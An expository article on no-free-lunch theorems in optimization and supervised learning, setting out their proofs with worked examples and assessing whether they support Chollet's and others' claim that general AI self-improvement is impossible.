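# No-free-lunch theorems and the case against general self-improvement

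## The argument from no-free-lunch theorems, and the terms it uses

No-free-lunch theorems are results in the mathematics of optimization and machine learning. Each states that every algorithm has the same expected performance when averaged over problems in a specified way. On that average, a method refined over decades does no better than blind guessing. David Wolpert published the first of these theorems, which concern learning from examples. Soon afterwards, Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved counterparts for search, the task of finding a good solution among many candidates. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, put the citations of the 1997 paper alone at more than 10,000. Some writers have concluded from the theorems that no AI system can become better at problems in general, and hence that a machine cannot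 keep improving itself indefinitely.

François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, made this argument in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He was attacking an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1960s paragraph on it jefftk (2026) quotes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Chollet gives a modern version in an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. In this version, building a general problem-solver is itself a problem, so a general problem-solver could work on it, perhaps better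 than people can, and start adjusting its own algorithms. His first objection was to the definition of intelligence he thought this story relied on.

Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) reprints the short passage in which Chollet's essay makes the objection. Chollet denies that "general" intelligence exists. He writes that we know this, on an abstract level, from the no-free-lunch theorem, which he takes to mean that "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He infers that intelligence, if it too is a problem-solving algorithm, makes sense only in relation to a particular problem. He gives the example of the AI systems of 2017, which played Go or sorted images into 10,000 known categories and did little else. He also says that an octopus is intelligent at being an octopus,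 and a human at being human.

Chollet extends the argument to self-improvement with a thought experiment. He imagines a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and asks whether it would learn to use its eight limbs, or live more than a few days. Chollet thinks that human intelligence depends on built-in expectations of hands that grab and eyes that move in a head. If intelligence is tied to a body, an environment and an upbringing, then nobody can raise it without limit by adjusting the brain alone, any more than a factory can raise its output just by speeding up the conveyor belt. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes these passages in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which answers the essay almost line by line. He objects here that the real world is far more orderly than an average over all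 possible problems.

Chollet's essay also makes empirical arguments that are separate from the theorem. He observes that none of the billions of human brains has, on its own, designed an intelligence greater than itself, and he expects bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy and in science to slow any self-improving process.

### The argument in five steps

Chollet moves from the theorem to the denial of general intelligence in about three sentences. Written out in full, with the premises he leaves unstated, and carried through to the conclusion that self-improvement in general is impossible, the argument runs like this:

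1. Averaged over all possible problems, with equal weight on each, every algorithm performs as well as every other, random guessing included.
2. "General" ability means ability over all possible problems.
3. A self-improving system is an algorithm in the theorem's sense, however often it rewrites itself.
4. The distribution over problems that the system faces (how probable each problem is) is fixed in advance, and it is uniform, or near enough.
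5. So no system can improve in general. Whatever it gains on some problems it loses on others.

The theorem supplies only step 1. Step 2 is a claim about what a word means, step 3 about how to model a machine that changes its own code, and step 4 about the world. Wolpert explicitly excludes step 4 from the mathematics, writing that nobody should read the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution over problems, which the proofs use as a tool.

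Chollet's gloss on the theorem combines steps 1 and 2, and his phrase "if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm" comes close to step 3. He does not state step 4 in the passage. Step 5 is stronger than anything he concludes, since he accepts that civilization as a whole, AI included, keeps improving its ability to solve problems, and he expects this to continue at a roughly linear pace. He rules out a single agent that raises its own intelligence arbitrarily far by working on itself. The five-step version is still useful because only a conclusion as strong as step 5 would show that open-ended self-improvement is impossible and not merely slow.

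### Other versions of the argument

Two years before Chollet, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy listed the theorems among many possible limits on self-improving software in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). He considers a system that searches the space of possible mind designs for its successor, and argues that this search is computationally hopeless because, by the no-free-lunch theorems, the system has no information with which to narrow the space. Yampolskiy thus applies the theorems to the search for a better design, while Chollet applies them to how well any design could perform once found. Under a separate heading, and without using the theorems, Yampolskiy also makes an argument close to step 5. He writes that no change to a program is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area always comes with a loss in another,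 and that it is unclear how to rank a program that is better at chess against one that is better at poker.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel published his own version of the argument in July 2017, now available on The Intrinsic Perspective as *superintelligence is a free lunch*. He prefers to rely on a broader "No Free Lunch principle" rather than the proof. Under this principle, adapting a brain or a network to one task handicaps it at others. He compares a superintelligence to a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than whatever already lives there, hardier than a tardigrade and a better hunter than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that such an organism could never be built, though it can be defined.

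Writers were still making the argument in 2026. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to argue against definitions of artificial general intelligence that claim true generality.

### Problems and algorithms

Several words in the five steps have technical meanings narrower than their everyday ones. A problem, also called a target function, is a function f from a finite set of inputs X to a finite set of values Y, unknown to the algorithm at the start. Suppose there are three closed boxes, each either holding a coin or empty. X is the set of boxes, Y contains the two values "coin" and "empty", and each problem is one way of filling all three boxes, such as coin, empty, coin. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such problems. In general, the number of possible problems is the size of Y raised to the power of the size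 of X, so it grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The requirement that both sets be finite is less restrictive than it may seem. Wolpert and Macready point out that any optimization program on a digital computer meets it, because the computer stores real numbers in a fixed number of bits. People often use the word "problem" for a whole family of functions rather than a single function. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Each map gives a different function, with the possible tours as inputs and their lengths as values.

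A search algorithm is a rule that takes everything observed so far and picks the next input to try. "Open the left box first; if it holds a coin, open the middle one next, and otherwise the right one" is a search algorithm for the boxes. Wolpert and Macready judge an algorithm by the values it has found, and they count only the distinct inputs it has tried, not its running time. A learning algorithm is a rule that takes data it is given and produces an estimate of the whole function, including its values at inputs that are not in the data. For example, a learner that has seen coins in the left and middle boxes might predict a coin in the right one.

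The definition also covers procedures that choose among learning methods. Wolpert describes a scientist who tests several favourite methods against each other on the available data and uses whichever does best. Because the set of methods is fixed, the scientist's procedure is itself a rule from data to an estimate, so it counts as one learning algorithm. Step 3 is attractive because a program that rewrites itself in response to what it observes also looks, from the outside, like one rule from observations to actions.

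### Distributions over problems

A distribution over problems, P(f), also called the prior over problems, gives the probability that the algorithm faces each function f. If the person who fills the three boxes always treats them alike, only two of the eight problems, all coins and all empty, have any probability, and opening one box shows what is in the other two. People rely on such distributions without writing them down. Wolpert and Macready say that an engineer who uses the same program for every travelling salesman problem of a certain class is acting as though P(f) were zero outside that class.

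The uniform distribution gives every possible function the same probability, which is one eighth in the box example. Under this distribution, the contents of one box carry no information about the others. Suppose the left and middle boxes turn out to hold coins. Two of the eight problems remain, one with a coin in the right box and one without, and they are equally probable. A learner that predicts a third coin will be right half the time, and so will a learner that predicts an empty box.

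Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a larger example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Take functions whose inputs and values are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and suppose we have observed that the value at 4 is 4, the value at 8 is 8, and the value at 11 is 11. We want to predict the value at 0. The function could have any of 19 values at each of the other 16 inputs, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. For each possible value at 0, exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions, about 15 quintillion, give that value. Someone who started from the uniform distribution would therefore assign each value a probability of 1 in 19, the same as before seeing the data.

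Besides uniformity, step 4 assumes that P(f) is set in advance and does not depend on what the learner does. This is the fixed-distribution assumption. It holds for the boxes if someone fills them before the player arrives and ignores how the player plays. It fails if that person watches the first round and then decides how to fill the boxes for the next. The two assumptions are independent, because a distribution can be fixed without being uniform.

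### Inductive bias

Most people who see that a function has the values 4, 8 and 11 at the inputs 4, 8 and 11 will predict that its value at 0 is 0. They do so because of an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one prediction to another when the data allow both. Ebtekar and colleagues give the sunrise as an everyday example. The Sun has risen every day so far, but this does not logically imply that it will rise tomorrow, so anyone who expects it to is assuming something about how the past relates to the future.

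In the number example the preferred guess is the function f₁(x) = x. Ebtekar and colleagues set beside it the rival

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 19. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ matches all three observations as exactly as f₁ does. At 0, however, the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9, and so f₂ predicts 9 where f₁ predicts 0. Nothing in the data favours either function. One could appeal to a liking for low-degree polynomials, but that liking is itself a bias, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that it does badly on other functions that people also find simple, such as one that rounds each number down to the nearest ten.

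For a learner that reasons by updating probabilities, the bias is in its initial distribution. Giving f₁ more initial probability than f₂ is a bias towards f₁, and starting from the uniform distribution means having no bias.

### Self-improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which a system helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, and an evaluator determines what counts as "better". The evaluator can be a set of software tests, a proof checker, another AI model or a human rater. For example, a language model improves its own output when it drafts a program, runs the tests, and revises the draft until they pass.

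Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement works against a fixed, external evaluator, as with the program and its tests. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the machinery by which it improves, and nothing outside it stays fixed. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed, from 2024 to 2026, study the bounded kind. Yampolskiy makes a related distinction by asking whether a system gets better at getting better. He imagines a program that makes other programs run faster and is applied to its own code. The first pass might yield a 20% gain and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gains would stop. The program would have improved itself without entering the accelerating loop that Good described.

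The no-free-lunch argument is directed at general self-improvement, in which a system changes itself so that it performs better across a wide range of tasks, including tasks it was not tuned on. Suppose a coding agent rewrites its own tools and keeps each rewrite that raises its score on a set of programming exercises. The higher score is self-improvement by Chen and colleagues' definition, with the exercises as evaluator. To count as general self-improvement, the rewrites would also have to help with work that wasn't used to choose them, such as work in other programming languages or outside programming.

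## The optimization theorem and its proof

Step 1's claim that all algorithms tie when every problem has equal weight is a theorem with a short proof. With |X| inputs and |Y| values, there are |Y|^|X| possible problems. In Wolpert and Macready's setting, the algorithm must treat the problem f as a black box, which means it can submit an input x and get back the value f(x) but has no other access to f. This excludes some standard methods. Branch and bound, for example, doesn't qualify because it discards groups of candidates using bounds calculated from partial solutions, and a black box gives values only for complete candidates.

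After m queries, the algorithm has a sample, which is the ordered list of the m distinct inputs tried so far and their values. The algorithm is a rule that assigns to every possible sample one input not yet in it, based only on the sample. A program that edits its own code partway through the search fits this model, as step 3 of the argument requires, as long as the edits depend only on the sample.

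Every query counts towards m, even if the program does not move to the point it evaluated. For example, a hill-descending program evaluates all the neighbours of its current position and moves to the lowest. Wolpert and Macready count all of those neighbours.

The last part of the setup is a performance measure, which can be any function of the sequence of values in the sample. If low values are good, a natural choice is the lowest value found so far. In a preface added after publication, *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers* (English, 1996) states the tacit assumption that the optimizers being compared differ only in how they pick inputs, not in how they turn the resulting values into a final answer.

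### Theorem 1

For an algorithm a and a problem f, let P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, a) be the probability that the first m queries return exactly the values y₁, …, yₘ, in that order. If a involves no randomness, this is 1 for the sequence that a actually produces on f, and 0 for every other sequence. Theorem 1 states that for any two algorithms a and b, any m and any sequence of values,

Σ_f P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, b),

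where the sum runs over all |Y|^|X| problems. Dividing both sides by the number of problems turns the sums into averages under the uniform distribution.

For deterministic algorithms, the formula means that any given sequence of values comes up on equally many problems, whichever algorithm does the searching. An algorithm's score depends only on this sequence, so for any score k, the number of problems on which an algorithm scores exactly k is the same for all algorithms. Igel and Toussaint state the theorem in this form in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It is a stronger result than equal averages, because it shows that all algorithms have the same distribution of scores.

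### The eight problems on three inputs

The three boxes from the previous section are the smallest useful example. We number them 1, 2 and 3 and write each problem as three digits, with 1 for a coin and 0 for an empty box, so 010 has a coin only in box 2. A player using algorithm A opens the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3. A player using algorithm B opens box 1 first, then box 3 if box 1 was empty, or box 2 if it held a coin. Each player stops after two boxes and hopes to find at least one coin.

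| Problem | Values seen with A | Coin found? | Values seen with B | Coin found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | no | 0, 0 | no |
| 001 | 0, 0 | no | 0, 1 | yes |
| 010 | 0, 1 | yes | 0, 0 | no |
| 011 | 0, 1 | yes | 0, 1 | yes |
| 100 | 1, 0 | yes | 1, 0 | yes |
| 101 | 1, 0 | yes | 1, 0 | yes |
| 110 | 1, 1 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |
| 111 | 1, 1 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |

Each player finds a coin on six of the eight problems. A wins on 010, where the coin is in the middle box and B opens the right one instead. B wins on 001, where the coin is in the right box. They tie on the other six. As Theorem 1 requires, each of the four possible sequences (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) appears exactly twice in each player's column.

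Unlike A, B adapts to what the player has seen, but adapting gains nothing here. There are three choices for the first box, two for the second if the first holds a coin, and two if it is empty, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 rules for opening two boxes. All twelve find a coin on six problems. A program that rewrote itself after opening the first box would still be following one of these rules, so it would also find a coin on six problems.

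Igel and Toussaint give a formula for how long the search takes when exactly n of the inputs are good. Averaged over all such problems, any algorithm that never repeats a query needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) queries to find a good input. With three boxes and one coin, this is 4/2 = 2. For the problems 100, 010 and 001, A's player finds the coin on tries 1, 2 and 3, and B's player finds it on tries 1, 3 and 2. With one good input among a million, every such algorithm needs about half a million queries on average.

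*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) works through the next larger case, with four inputs, sixteen functions and all 24 fixed orders of visiting the inputs. The results on these functions were consistent with the theorem. Sroka then built new sets of functions by adding and subtracting the original ones, and on these sets some orders did better than others.

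### The proof

Suppose P(f) is uniform. Picking a problem at random is then the same as rolling a fair |Y|-sided die once for each input to set its value. The proof follows a search as it reveals these rolls one query at a time.

1. The algorithm has seen nothing yet, so its first input x₁ is the same for every problem. The value there is y₁ with probability 1/|Y|, and this would be true of any other first input.
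2. Suppose the first query returned y₁. The rule now picks a second input x₂, and the choice may depend on y₁ in any way at all. But x₂ is a new input with its own die roll, independent of the roll at x₁. The value at x₂ is therefore y₂ with probability 1/|Y|, whichever new input the rule picked.
3. The same holds at every later query. However the rule uses the values seen so far, it can only choose among inputs whose values are independent of them all, and each of these inputs gives the next value in the sequence with probability 1/|Y|.
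4. Multiplying the m steps together, the probability of the whole sequence y₁, …, yₘ is (1/|Y|)^m. The algorithm does not appear in this expression, so the probability is the same for all algorithms.

Multiplying by the number of problems gives the sums in Theorem 1, each of which equals |Y|^(|X| − m). In the box example this is 2^(3 − 2) = 2, which is why every sequence appeared twice in each column.

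English compares the inputs to identical roulette wheels. A gambler may study all the previous spins before choosing the next wheel, but the choice doesn't change the odds. Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction on m, with much bookkeeping, but the idea is the same. Summing over all problems ensures that past performance has no bearing on future performance. In the lecture slides *No Free Lunch* (2024), Toussaint calls their proof "overly complicated" and replaces it with three lines of probability. Toussaint considers the theorem almost trivial and thinks the hard part is interpreting it.

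The proof needs every query to go to a new input. If the rule could return to x₁, the next value would be y₁ with certainty, and step 3 would fail.

The argument also covers randomized algorithms, which pick the next input by chance, with odds that may depend on the sample. Toussaint's version handles them directly. The probability that the next value is y is an average, over the unseen inputs, of the probability that each has the value y, weighted by how likely the algorithm is to pick that input. Each of these probabilities is 1/|Y|, so their average is too, whatever the weights. A player who picks between A and B at random, with equal odds, still finds a coin in a box with probability 6/8. Blind random search is one of these algorithms, so the theorem implies that no method beats guessing on average. Wolpert and Macready prove a companion theorem for problems that change during the search.

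### Equal averages do not mean poor results

English shows that methods can perform well even though they all tie with guessing. Under the uniform distribution, the probability that n distinct queries all return values in the lowest fraction q of the range is qⁿ. For q = 0.99, this probability falls to 1% after 458 queries. Any method that does not repeat queries has a 99.99% chance of finding a value in the top 0.001% of the range in fewer than a million queries. Good values are as common as bad ones, and a uniformly random problem has no structure that helps or hinders the search for them.

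The theorem also allows one algorithm to beat another by a margin that the other never matches. Wolpert and Macready construct two such algorithms, and a way of scoring two queries, for a case with three inputs and three possible values. On one problem the algorithms score 0 and 2. The loser never wins by 2 on any other problem, but makes up the difference through smaller wins. They call this a head-to-head minimax distinction. A user who mostly wants to avoid losing badly to the alternative would have a reason to prefer one algorithm without knowing anything about P(f). Wolpert and Macready said in 1997 that very little was known about how common such pairs are.

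### The price of doing well on a benchmark

Every algorithm has the same total score over all problems, so an advantage on one set of problems means an equal disadvantage on the rest. For example, A outscores B by 1 to 0 on problem 010 but trails by 5 to 6 on the other seven problems combined. Wolpert concludes that, when the goal is a low value, hill-descending loses to hill-ascending, which moves toward high values, on as many problems as it wins, with each win and loss weighted by its size.

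In *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the 1997 paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian apply this to researchers who show that their new search method beats the alternatives on a set of test problems. They write that such researchers are "actually proving it's worse", because the method must underperform on average over all problems outside the test set.

This is true of the average, but the loss per problem can be extremely small. With 100 inputs, each assigned a value of 0 or 1, there are 2^100 problems, or about 10³⁰. If a new method scores one point more than random search on each of a thousand test problems, it must lose a thousand points in total on the others, which is less than 10⁻²⁷ of a point per problem. The theorem does not require any of this loss to fall on problems that somebody will want to solve. Step 5 of the argument, that a system's gains on some problems are matched by losses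 on others, is correct about the total. It would limit self-improvement in practice only if the losses fell on problems the system actually meets.

### What the theorem leaves out

Wolpert and Macready state that their results do not cover performance measures based on clock time. Two programs that query the same inputs in the same order count as equal, even if one takes a second to choose each input and the other takes a year. They contrast their approach with computational complexity theory, which studies the resources a computation needs and largely ignores the statistics of search. A self-improving system that rewrites its code to halve the time each step takes has made a real gain on every problem, but Theorem 1 does not cover that gain.

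**Repeated queries.** Many real programs don't record where they have searched, so they often evaluate the same input twice. Wolpert and Macready don't count these repeats because their number depends in a complicated way on both the algorithm and the problem, which would make their effect impossible to filter out mathematically afterwards. If repeats are counted, the algorithms no longer tie. A player who opens one of the three boxes at random on each of two tries, possibly the same box twice, finds a coin with probability 2/3, compared with 3/4 for A and B.

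*Beyond No Free Lunch* (Marshall and Hinton, 2009) generalizes the point by comparing a randomly chosen enumeration, which goes through the inputs in some order without repeats, with a randomly chosen algorithm that does repeat. At any stage of the search, the enumeration can be expected to do at least as well, whatever the distribution over problems, provided that seeing more values never lowers the score. Marshall and Hinton also note that an enumeration can avoid repeats using memory that grows only with the logarithm of |X|. This answers an earlier objection that a program would need too much memory because it would have to store every input it had visited.

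Evaluating an input again is unnecessary only if it always returns the same value. Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, discuss a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Playing a machine again gives more evidence of its average, so the gambler has good reason to do so, and the theorem does not necessarily apply.

**Scores that depend on unseen values.** In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready also stress that the score must depend on the problem only through the sampled values. They study games in which a player trains and then meets an opponent who picks the most damaging reply. Suppose the player has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every combination pays the player 0 or 1. A problem is then one of sixteen possible tables of four payoffs. The player may look up two entries before committing to a move, and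 the final score is the worse of that move's two payoffs, even if the player never looked up that payoff.

A sensible player looks up one reply to the first move. If it yields 1, the player checks the other reply to the same move. If it yields 0, the first move can no longer guarantee a 1, so the player looks up a reply to the second move instead. This player chooses a move that yields 1 against both replies on seven of the sixteen tables. A player who does the reverse, switching moves after a 1 and staying with the same move after a 0, does so on six. Here one way of searching beats another on a uniform average, because checking another reply to a move that has already failed uses up a query without affecting the choice.

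The theorem still holds for some measures that involve unseen values. Toussaint scores a search by how far the values it found were from the best value anywhere in the problem. The search may never reach the input with the best value, but that value depends only on the problem, so all algorithms still tie on average.

**Continuous problems.** The theorem requires both X and Y to be finite. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) calls continuous optimization a clear case where the theorem does not apply, because continuous functions cannot satisfy its assumptions. If a function is smooth, its slope at one point shows which way is downhill, so its value there is informative about nearby values. Toussaint thinks the core of the result still holds. If values at distant inputs carry no information about each other, no algorithm can make an informed choice about where to search next, except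 by staying close to where it has already searched.

### Performance as a match between algorithm and problems

Wolpert and Macready give the theorem a geometric reading that also applies when P(f) is not uniform. The probability that algorithm a produces a given sequence of values is

P(y₁, …, yₘ | m, a) = Σ_f P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, a) P(f).

The right-hand side is the inner product of two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Each vector has one entry per problem. One describes only the algorithm, and the other is P(f), which describes the world and doesn't depend on the algorithm. Performance depends on how closely the two vectors are aligned.

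In the box example the vectors have eight entries. Adding the vectors for the sequences that contain a coin gives a vector with a 1 for each problem on which the player succeeds. In the order of the table, A's vector is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and B's is (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The uniform distribution is the vector with 1/8 in every place, and its inner product with either of them is 6/8. Suppose instead that whoever fills the boxes favours the middle one, so that 010 has probability 1/2 and the other seven problems have probability 1/14 each. A's player then succeeds with probability 1/2 + 5/14, about 86%, and B's with probability 6/14, about 43%. The algorithms are the same as before, but P(f) is now more closely aligned with A's vector than with B's.

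In this picture the uniform distribution lies along the diagonal, where every problem has equal weight. By Theorem 1, the vectors of all algorithms for a given sequence of values have the same projection onto the diagonal, so they lie on a cone around it. If P(f) lies on the diagonal, it is equally close to all of these vectors, but off the diagonal it can be closer to some than to others.

Wolpert and Macready attribute the success of practical algorithms to their fit with the problems people want to solve. For example, years of research on the travelling salesman problem have produced methods that suit the maps of interest. It is hard to write down the distribution over those maps, and also hard to calculate the best algorithm for a given P(f). English's 1996 paper described optimizers as having prior information about the problems they do well on, but in a later preface English regards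 this as a mistake. A practitioner can have information about a problem and build an algorithm to suit it, but the algorithm has only a bias in how it picks inputs, which may or may not suit the next problem.

To recommend an algorithm, one has to know which problems P(f) favours, not just that it favours some. A player who knows that the person filling the boxes has a favourite problem, but not which one, has no reason to prefer A to B. Wolpert and Macready argue that structure in a class of problems justifies choosing a particular algorithm only if the practitioner knows the structure and builds it into the algorithm. Otherwise, good results depend on what they call a "fortuitous matching".

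Wolpert later warned against reading step 4 into the theorems. His warning is consistent with the 1997 paper, in which Wolpert and Macready write that the problems a practitioner faces will certainly not be uniformly distributed. They say their choice of the uniform case was "motivated more from theoretical rather than pragmatic concerns". They add that the result does not depend on uniformity, because all algorithms also perform equally well on average under some non-uniform distributions.

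## The supervised-learning theorems

Unlike a search algorithm, a learning algorithm has to predict values for inputs that were not in its training data, and testing it on training inputs is a poor measure of how well it does this. Its error on inputs outside the training data is called off-training-set error. Suppose there are two possible values, and a learner memorizes its training data and guesses at random everywhere else. If 90% of the cases it is later tested on repeat training inputs, it gets only 5% of all cases wrong, but its off-training-set error is 50%.

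Most learning theorists measure error over all new cases, including those that repeat the training data. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, left the repeats out. He explains in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) that the usual measure mixes an algorithm's ability to recall its data with its ability to generalize from them. He considers off-training-set error a tool for separating the two abilities, not the right or wrong measure. Wolpert had already proved, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that pure reasoning cannot link a good fit to the training data with low error on other cases. Anyone who trains a network to fit its data and then trusts its predictions is therefore assuming something about the physical world.

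### Counting the functions that fit

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A problem labels each kind "tasty" or "not tasty", so there are 2⁸ = 256 problems. Suppose a learner has tried every kind except the two that are both hot and bright, and none of the six was tasty. Four problems fit these data, one for each way of labelling the two untried kinds. The hot, bright, smelly kind is tasty in two of them and not in the other two, so either prediction is right in half of the four problems.

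Ebtekar and colleagues give the general count for n inputs and k possible values when the learner has observed the values at m inputs.

1. The observations fix m values and leave n − m inputs free. Each free input can take any of k values, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data.
2. Now pick one unseen input and fix its value as well. This leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so exactly k^(n−m−1) of the fitting functions have that value there.
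3. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1/k. If P(f) is uniform, every prediction at an unseen input is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k.
4. This is true for every training set and every unseen input, so it stays true on average over them. Every learner has an expected off-training-set error of 1 − 1/k.

In the oatmeal example, the expected error is 1/2. As with search, learners tie on the whole spread of scores, not just the average. Whatever a learner predicts for the two untried kinds, it gets both right on one of the four remaining problems, one right on two, and neither right on one.

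The result also holds when the labels are noisy. Suppose a given kind of bowl is tasty only some of the time, and its probability of being tasty is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that every learner's expected off-training-set error is still 1/2.

The result depends on how mistakes are scored. The count uses zero-one loss, which treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Wolpert (1995) points out that some algorithms are better than others under different scoring rules, such as squared error. If the possible values are 0, 1 and 2, all equally likely, a learner that always predicts 1 has an average squared error of 2/3, while one that always predicts 0 has 5/3. The first learner does better because its prediction is never off by more than 1, and it achieves this without using the data.

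Schaffer's *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994) cites Wolpert's earlier work and presents a parallel result. Schaffer's law states that better-than-guessing performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally worse-than-guessing performance in others. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995), by Rao and colleagues, accepts the law but objects that it adds up performance over all problems without considering how probable each one is. Rao and colleagues concluded that the law matters only in "a uniformly random universe".

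### Choosing the model with the worst score

Practitioners often use cross-validation to choose between learning methods. They train each method on part of the data, score it on the part they held back, and keep the method with the fewest mistakes. Anti-cross-validation does the same but keeps the method with the most mistakes. Both are learning algorithms, so under the uniform distribution they have the same expected off-training-set error.

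Wolpert's example uses two simple methods. The majority learner predicts the most common label in its training data for every unseen input, and the anti-majority learner predicts the least common. In the oatmeal case, all six bowls were "not tasty". Trained on any five, the majority learner predicts the sixth correctly and the anti-majority learner gets it wrong. Cross-validation therefore selects the majority learner, which predicts that the two hot, bright bowls are not tasty, while anti-cross-validation selects the anti-majority learner, which predicts that both are tasty.

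| The two untried bowls | Error of cross-validation | Error of anti-cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| neither tasty | 0 | 1 |
| only the smelly one tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| only the other one tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| both tasty | 1 | 0 |

Both columns average 1/2, so the majority learner's perfect record on six bowls counts for nothing on the other two.

Wolpert also considers a distribution under which only the two constant functions are possible, so the inputs are labeled either all 1 or all 0. Here anti-cross-validation is always wrong. The theorem then implies that anti-cross-validation must beat random guessing under some other distribution. Cross-validation must do worse than guessing there, since the two procedures make opposite predictions and their error rates add up to 1. In the oatmeal example, this happens if the cook always makes the hot, bright bowls the opposite of the rest and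 the learner always trains on the other six kinds. Cross-validation then gets both remaining kinds wrong every time, and anti-cross-validation gets both right.

A coding agent that selects changes to its own tools by their scores on held-out exercises is using a form of cross-validation. If the uniform distribution described its future tasks, the agent would do just as well by keeping the changes that scored worst. Few people would believe this about real programming work, which is a reason to doubt that the uniform distribution describes it.

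### The worst-case theorem

The version taught in most machine-learning courses comes from the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014). It concerns problems with two labels and a learner that receives m training examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. For any such learner, there is a distribution of examples that some function labels perfectly, but on which the learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Error here is the chance of mislabeling a new example from the same distribution, including one whose input appeared in training.

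The proof reuses the counting argument:

1. Choose 2m inputs and let each come up equally often, in training and afterwards. There are 2^(2m) ways to label them.
2. The m examples reveal at most m of the labels, so a new case has at least a 1/2 chance of being an input the learner has not seen. On unseen inputs the learner's error averages 1/2 over all the labellings. Its overall error therefore averages at least 1/4.
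3. If the average over labellings is at least 1/4, then there is at least one labelling for which this learner's expected error is at least 1/4. Take that labelling as the problem.
4. Let p be the probability that the learner's error on this problem is 1/8 or more. Its expected error is at most p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/8, and this can reach 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7.

*No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) contains a computer-checked proof of the textbook theorem. The constants 1/7 and 1/8 come from using only 2m inputs, and a larger pool of inputs gives a stronger result. With 1,000 training examples and 100,000 equally common inputs, at least 99% of the inputs don't appear in the examples, so some labelling gives the learner an expected error of at least 49.5%. MLweb's *No free lunch theorems* states the limiting case, in which the expected error can be arbitrarily close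 to 1/2.

The proof averages over labellings to show that a bad one exists, but the theorem does not assume any probability distribution over them. For every learner, there is a problem on which it fails and another learner succeeds. For example, a learner that ignores its data and always outputs the correct labelling for that problem makes no mistakes on it, though it fails badly on other problems.

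Almost any realistic training set contains fewer than half the possible inputs. For example, there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. But the bad case also needs the examples to be spread over many inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) measures this spread by Rényi entropy, which is low when a few inputs account for most of the cases. If the entropy is known to be small, the bad case can't be constructed by making a large pool of inputs equally common, so the original theorem no longer applies. The paper proves a replacement theorem that accounts for a limit on entropy, under a condition on the number of training examples.

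### Which theorem the argument against self-improvement needs

Step 5 of the argument, that losses cancel gains, is a claim about totals, so it needs both Wolpert's theorem and step 4, the premise of a uniform distribution. If step 4 were true, no rewrite of a program could change its expected off-training-set error, whether the program chose the rewrite carefully or at random.

The textbook theorem does not depend on step 4, but its conclusion is much weaker. Applied to a self-improving system, it shows that each version fails on some problem that another learner could handle. This rules out a perfect final version, but not a second version that is better than the first on a great many problems and worse on none, or a third that improves on the second in the same way.

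Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on computable methods for predicting infinite sequences of zeros and ones. Under several definitions of success, Belot proved that for every method there is another that succeeds on all the same sequences and more, so there are better and better methods but no best one. This shows that endless improvement is compatible with the absence of a universal learner, but not that a machine could find the better methods by itself.

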